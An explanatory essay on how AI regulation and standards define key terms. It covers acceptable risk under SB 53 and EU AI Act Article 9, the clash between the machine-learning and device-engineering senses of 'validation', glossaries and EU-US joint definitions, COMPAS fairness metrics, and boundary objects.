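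SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". The statute thus includes the protection for honest mistakes that Wiener had described in the perjury dispute. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 as well, even though the bill had dropped both "reasonable assurance" and the penalty of perjury.

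New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The test concerned the risk itself, so a developer couldn't defend a dangerous release by showing that it had been careful. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's system of published frameworks and incident reports.

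### Acceptable risk under Article 9

The EU's legislators had to make a similar choice in Article 9 of the AI Act. A provider of a high-risk system must reduce the system's risks until the residual risk, which remains after safeguards, "is judged to be acceptable", so the meaning of "acceptable" determines when the provider may stop. *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2023) describes the article as a backup for the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and human oversight. Those requirements won't remove every risk, so the provider has to find the remaining ones and reduce them further.

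The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Fraser and Bello y Villarino trace the phrase to EU law on medical devices. ISO 14971, an international standard for these devices, had treated the phrase as similar to "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a manufacturer consider cost. The Commission objected in 2010, and the 2012 European edition stated that manufacturers must reduce every risk "without there being room for economic considerations".

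The bodies that certify medical devices then reported that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised companies to put their cost calculations in a separate document. The clash between "possible" and "reasonably practicable" changed a technical standard, and the Commission gave the wording as its reason. But new terms would not have ended the disagreement, because the Commission and the standard's drafters differed over whether cost should count.

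The EU's later regulation on medical devices softened "as far as possible" by defining it. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". They needn't, for example, turn an electrosurgical tool's power down so far that the tool no longer works. The Commission copied the phrase into its AI proposal but left out this definition.

In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that residual risk be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and that providers reduce risks "as far as technically feasible". The final text, as the AI Act Explorer reproduces it, adopts the technical feasibility standard but omits "reasonably" from the judgement of acceptability. The article does use the word elsewhere, requiring providers to identify "reasonably foreseeable" risks and evaluate those that may arise from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It also covers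 only risks that providers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or by providing adequate technical information.

Scholars disagree about how far providers must reduce risk. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads Article 9 as requiring them to reduce it until any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate, much as in British safety law. Article 9 mentions neither gross disproportion nor practicability, and the source he cites there is about investment risk. Martin Ebers, a law professor, thinks the Act generally leaves no room for weighing a system's risks against its usefulness. Fraser and Bello y Villarino want providers to weigh costs and benefits openly, with doubts resolved in favour of caution. They wrote before the Act's final text existed, so their argument bears more on what the law should require than on what it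 does require.

If the warehouse robots were a high-risk system, these readings would lead to different decisions about the sensor. A literal reader of that clause would require the sensor because it is technically feasible. It costs three times the harm it would avoid, so a reader who applies the Learned Hand formula would not require it, but one who follows Teichmann and uses a factor of 10 would. The manufacturer might also argue that it can't "reasonably" mitigate a risk at that cost, which would take the risk outside Article 9. That argument goes too far, because the risks that are most expensive to reduce would then escape any judgement of whether they are acceptable.

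The drafting history also counts against a simple cost-benefit test. Legislators considered the phrase "reasonably judged to be acceptable" but left out "reasonably", and they didn't adopt the benefit-risk ratio from medical devices. But they also dropped "as far as possible", and they require "appropriate and targeted" measures, which would be odd if cost never mattered. The text probably lets a provider reject some precautions as excessive, but it doesn't specify how excessive they have to be.

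Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge a danger in leaving this to providers, who have a financial interest in resolving doubts cheaply. They recommend that regulators issue guidance and that the people affected have a say. Under the draft standard prEN 18228, the provider decides how much risk is acceptable, and the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027, so courts may not settle the question for years. Until then, a manufacturer that rejects the €3 million sensor would be wise to record its reasons, including the cost.

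## Glossaries, joint definitions and other repairs

Regulators, standards bodies and researchers have tried to stop specialists from misreading each other by collecting rival definitions, negotiating common ones and warning readers about particular words. None of these methods works on people who don't read the definitions. Opponents of California's SB 1047, for example, took "reasonable assurance" to mean a guarantee, although the bill ruled out that meaning. The word "validation" is a good test of each method because it has two technical meanings in AI.

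### Two meanings of validation

Suppose a company builds an AI tool that looks for skin cancer in photographs. It trains twenty versions of the model, tests each on 400 photographs it kept out of training, and picks the version with the best score. Machine-learning researchers call this step validation and the 400 photographs validation data. Medical device engineers use "validation" for a later step, showing that the finished tool does its intended job, such as finding cancers in photographs that family doctors take with their phones.

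A good result in the first step is weak evidence for the second. Suppose all twenty versions are really right about 90% of photographs. With only 400 photographs, each score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points

If the versions' scores vary independently, the best of twenty will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations too high, at 90 + 1.87 × 1.5 ≈ 92.8%. The company would believe its tool was right 93% of the time. In practice, similar models fail on many of the same photographs, so the overestimate is usually smaller. But if the 400 photographs came from a hospital's specialist camera, the tool might do far worse on pictures from phones, and the score would not reflect this.

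### A warning from the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, addresses this problem in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The guidance explains that AI developers often use "validation" to mean curating data or tuning a model. The FDA uses the definition in its device regulation, which requires objective evidence that a device can consistently meet the requirements of "a specific intended use". It advises companies not to use "validation" to mean tuning in their applications.

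The FDA's definition of "development" covers training, tuning and the checks that AI developers often call internal testing. The agency also limits "test data" to data for verification and validation, so the 400 photographs are development data.

Without the warning, a reviewer could misunderstand the skin-cancer company in at least two ways. If the company wrote that it "validated the model on 400 photographs with 93% accuracy", the reviewer could take this as evidence about family doctors' patients. If it wrote that it used the validation data to choose the model, which is proper in machine learning, the reviewer might conclude that it had spoiled its final test by using the test data to choose the model. The first misunderstanding is more dangerous for patients, especially if the company believes it has finished validation and never collects photographs from phones.

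FDA's warning isn't binding, because "should" in FDA guidance marks a recommendation. It also can't settle the meaning of "validation" outside the United States. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines "validation data" as data for evaluating a trained system and tuning it, which is the sense FDA wants companies to avoid. A company that sells the tool in both markets may therefore have to call the same 400 photographs validation data in Europe and development data in the United States.

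The regulation that FDA quotes has changed too. FDA planned to replace most of it on 2 February 2026, mainly with a reference to ISO 13485, the international standard on quality management for medical devices. FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar and promised to update the guidance's references, so the change probably doesn't affect what a company has to show.

The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. FDA had made finishing it a lower priority for the 2026 fiscal year, then a top priority for 2027, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Many companies have a use for the guidance, since FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

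Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient* reports that FDA's lengthy requests for more information have surprised applicants, and advises them to use the agency's preferred terms. The article doesn't attribute any of these requests to the word "validation".

### NIST's rival definitions

The FDA chose one meaning because its reviewers have to decide on applications. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has no such decision to make, lists competing definitions in its glossary of AI terms without choosing between them. Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Language of Trustworthy AI* that the aim is to make readers aware of a term's several meanings. Each term can have up to five definitions, taken from standards, journals, textbooks, dictionaries and a few websites.

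The glossary defines 511 terms. It has two or more definitions for 218 of them and only one for the other 293 (57%). When a term has only one, readers can't tell whether specialists agree on that definition or the compilers found no other.

A glossary that lists rival meanings is useful to someone who already suspects a problem. If a hospital's buyer looks up a word from a supplier's offer and finds two definitions, she can ask which one the supplier means. But the glossary doesn't show which meaning the supplier intended, and the supplier could defend whichever definition is easiest to meet.

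Other organisations also remove some of the variety when they copy from the list. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *AI glossary* takes its definitions from NIST unless it notes otherwise. Its entry for "trustworthy AI" lists desirable qualities, including safety, reliability, privacy and explainability.

The entry doesn't specify how much of each quality a system needs, or what to do if the most accurate version of the skin-cancer tool is also the hardest to explain. It also omits lawfulness, which comes first in the definition by the EU's expert group on AI. A state employee who reads only this entry won't learn that Europeans use the term differently.

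The certification body HITRUST borrowed many of NIST's definitions and altered some slightly to suit its programme. Its *Glossary additions* marks the altered ones and cites the originals, so readers can check what changed.

NIST's *Glossary* page still describes the spreadsheet as a beta version. Three years after the spreadsheet's release, the Health Sector Coordinating Council published its *AI Cyber Glossary* (2026) to provide the shared language that its compilers found missing in health care. NIST's general glossary had evidently not met that sector's needs, though it may never have been meant to.

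### What the EU and the United States agreed

In May 2023, experts from the EU and the United States compared definitions of 65 terms and adopted a final wording for each. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* doesn't aim for complete harmonisation, and accepts that the two legal systems may sometimes need different definitions.

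The columns headed "EU" and "U.S." don't always represent the two governments' positions. Both columns define "profiling" in the words of the EU's data protection law. For "safety", the EU column cites Amodei and colleagues, who mostly worked at American companies and universities. They describe AI safety as reducing the risk of accidents, such as harmful behaviour caused by a wrongly specified objective. The US column cites an international standard, by which a system should not, "under defined conditions", endanger human life, health, property or the environment.

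The experts chose the international standard's definition of safety, which is closer to a safety engineer's meaning. It covers harm from any cause, including a system that works exactly as its designers intended. But it leaves out fundamental rights, which the AI Act protects, and someone still has to define the conditions.

Other entries show how negotiation can produce a worse definition than either side started with. For "adversarial machine learning", the European definition described an input designed to make a model fail, and the American one described designing models that resist attacks. The experts combined the two, so the term covered both attack and defence. For "attack", they adopted the American wording, "Action targeting a learning system to cause malfunction". The European definition had described model inversion, in which someone uses a model's answers to reconstruct its training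 data. This does not require the model to malfunction, so the agreed definition excludes the European side's only example.

The experts postponed another 41 terms, including risk, harm, incident, misuse and developer, mostly because legislators were still defining them. The agreed list therefore omitted many of the words on which legal duties depend. "Validation" is on both the postponed and agreed lists, and its agreed definition is the one device engineers use.

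The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council added 13 terms and amended 24 for the second edition, in April 2024, after receiving 34 outside contributions. The new terms included life cycle, training data and deep fake, which the first edition had postponed, but not risk, harm or incident. The experts had set aside comments on postponed terms, so proposing a definition of "risk" could not have influenced the result.

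Nobody commented on 24 of the original 65 terms, and the experts took this as evidence of an emerging consensus. It is weak evidence, because the consultation lasted only four weeks and people may have had no strong views on "scalability" or "chatbot".

The consultation improved some entries. The second edition limits "adversarial machine learning" to the field of study and removes the sentence about inputs. It also corrects a slip in the entry on large language models, which had called models that classify text "discriminatory". The technical term is "discriminative", and the same list defined discrimination as unequal treatment.

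But a new entry brought back the problem with "validation". It describes the usual goal of training as minimising the model's total loss over "some validation set of examples", using the word in its machine-learning sense. The experts had defined the word in the other sense a year earlier, and neither edition warns readers about the difference.

### One definition for each term

ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 AI vocabulary from ISO and IEC, defines "validation" and "validation data" separately. Validation is confirmation, through objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. Validation data is data for comparing candidate models. A reader who looks up only "validation" may wrongly conclude that validation data is the evidence that a system meets those requirements.

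Other committees can cite these entries instead of writing their own, which saves time and keeps the standards consistent. CEN and CENELEC adopted the vocabulary as a European standard in 2023. But committees aren't obliged to reuse it, and even ISO and IEC published two definitions of robustness in the same year. ISO/IEC 22989 describes it as maintaining performance under "any circumstances", which no skin-cancer tool could do with a photo taken in the dark. The standard that the American experts cited requires a system to maintain performance only under "a variety of circumstances".

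A company that wants to comply with the AI Act also has to know how the European standards fit together. CEN and CENELEC are preparing technical report 18347 for this purpose. According to the abstract of CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, the report will explain how the standards relate to each other and to the Act, and give an overview of key terms.

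The report could help a provider who finds two meanings of "risk" in the draft cybersecurity standard, just as the annex on ISO 31000 in prEN 18228 may help readers who know that approach. But the report will contain no requirements or guidance, and using it will not give a provider a presumption of compliance. If it explained a term differently from how a harmonised standard defines it, a provider who wanted the presumption would have to follow the standard.

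### Fairness in court and in code

Fairness researchers have tried to resolve such differences by working across disciplines. They did so partly because of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people as higher-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high score meant about the same probability of reoffending for both groups.

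Some invented figures show how both statements can be true. Each group has 1,000 people, and the tool identifies 80% of those who will reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Others rated high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| Share of high-risk people who reoffend | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |

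A high rating is equally reliable in both groups, but people who won't reoffend are four times as likely to receive one if they are in group A. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues showed mathematically that if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally can't make its high ratings equally reliable for both and also equalise its rates of false positives and false negatives.

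In *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019), Deirdre Mulligan and colleagues argued that lawyers, philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists mean different things by "fairness", and that mixing these meanings had caused unproductive confusion. Their case study was risk assessment in criminal justice. They offered a set of questions that a team can use to work out where its members disagree, rather than a single definition.

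Such questions would have helped ProPublica and Northpointe see that they were measuring different things. They would still have disagreed about which measure matters more, because someone who fears wrongful detention has reason to care most about the last row of the table.

In *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019), Alice Xiang and Inioluwa Deborah Raji argued that computer scientists often misunderstand the terms they take from American discrimination law. One example is "disparate impact", which in employment law is a claim with several stages. A worker shows that a practice disadvantages a protected group, the employer may answer that the practice is necessary for the job, and the worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

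Many computer scientists reduced disparate impact to a ratio. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's. If a hiring tool accepts 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio is 0.6, and fairness software may report disparate impact. In court, the ratio alone would not settle the case. An engineer who tried to correct it by giving women a lower pass mark could violate the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids different cut-off scores for men and women in employment tests.

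The practice continued despite the criticism. In 2022 Elizabeth Anne Watkins, Michael McKenna and Jiahao Chen reported that popular fairness toolkits had built in the four-fifths rule as a measure of disparate impact. One widely used toolkit, AI Fairness 360, has a function called "disparate impact". The American experts on the EU–US list took their definition of bias from the same toolkit's glossary. By then the term was part of working software, and people using that software could easily miss a correction published in a research paper.

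### The case for leaving a word loose

All these repairs are based on the assumption that people cooperate better if they agree on what their words mean. In a 1989 study, the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer found that people cooperated without such agreement at the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, in the early twentieth century. The museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence for his theories about evolution and the environment. Its patron, Annie Alexander, wanted to preserve a record of California's disappearing wildlife. Amateur collectors enjoyed the outdoors, and trappers wanted payment for animals.

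These people worked together for decades without agreeing on why the work mattered. Star and Griesemer explained this with what they called boundary objects, which are definite enough for every group to recognise and loose enough for each to use in its own way. One example was a map of California. The collectors' maps showed trails and campsites and the biologists' showed ecological zones, but everyone used the same outline of the state.

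On one view, a loose term lets people start work and define the term more precisely as they learn. The Seoul commitments of 2024, for example, let each AI company choose what kind of threshold to set for severe risk. If the governments had insisted on a maximum number of expected deaths a year, some companies might have refused to sign, and others might have spent months disputing the number.

Insisting on precise definitions can also end a useful discussion too early. If the EU and the United States had insisted on defining "risk" in 2023, they might have failed to agree on the other 65 terms, or adopted a definition that legislators soon contradicted. A negotiated wording may also suit nobody, as the first entry on adversarial machine learning shows. Mulligan and colleagues thought that people could work together on fairness without agreeing on what it is.

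But the museum's history supports only part of this argument. Grinnell required collectors to record where and when they had caught each animal, in a standard form, because a biologist who studied the specimen years later could not ask them. Star and Griesemer considered these standard methods as important to the museum's success as the boundary objects. The groups could leave the purpose of the work vague because they had agreed on what to record about each specimen.

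An FDA application is more like the label, because its reviewers rely on a number that someone else produced and have to know whether 93% was measured during tuning or on the finished tool. The same applies to a regulator who adds up other people's incident reports. But a vague word in a joint declaration may do little damage until someone has to decide whether a signatory kept its promise.

### Whether the repairs reduced errors

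No study seems to have measured whether any of these glossaries, standards or warnings reduced mistakes. NIST counted terms and citations, and the EU and the United States counted comments. The corrections in their second edition improved the list, but don't show that it helped engineers or officials avoid errors. The toolkits that Watkins and colleagues examined suggest that publishing a correction may not be enough, although the researchers didn't compare error counts before and after 2019.

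FDA could test its warning fairly easily. Its reviewers already write to applicants when information is missing or unclear, so the agency could count how often they had to ask whether "validation" meant tuning, before and after January 2025. If those questions became rarer while questions on other subjects did not, the warning probably helped. To test a glossary, researchers could give two groups of engineers the same test report, let only one group consult the glossary, and compare how many in each group mistake the tuning score for evidence about patients.
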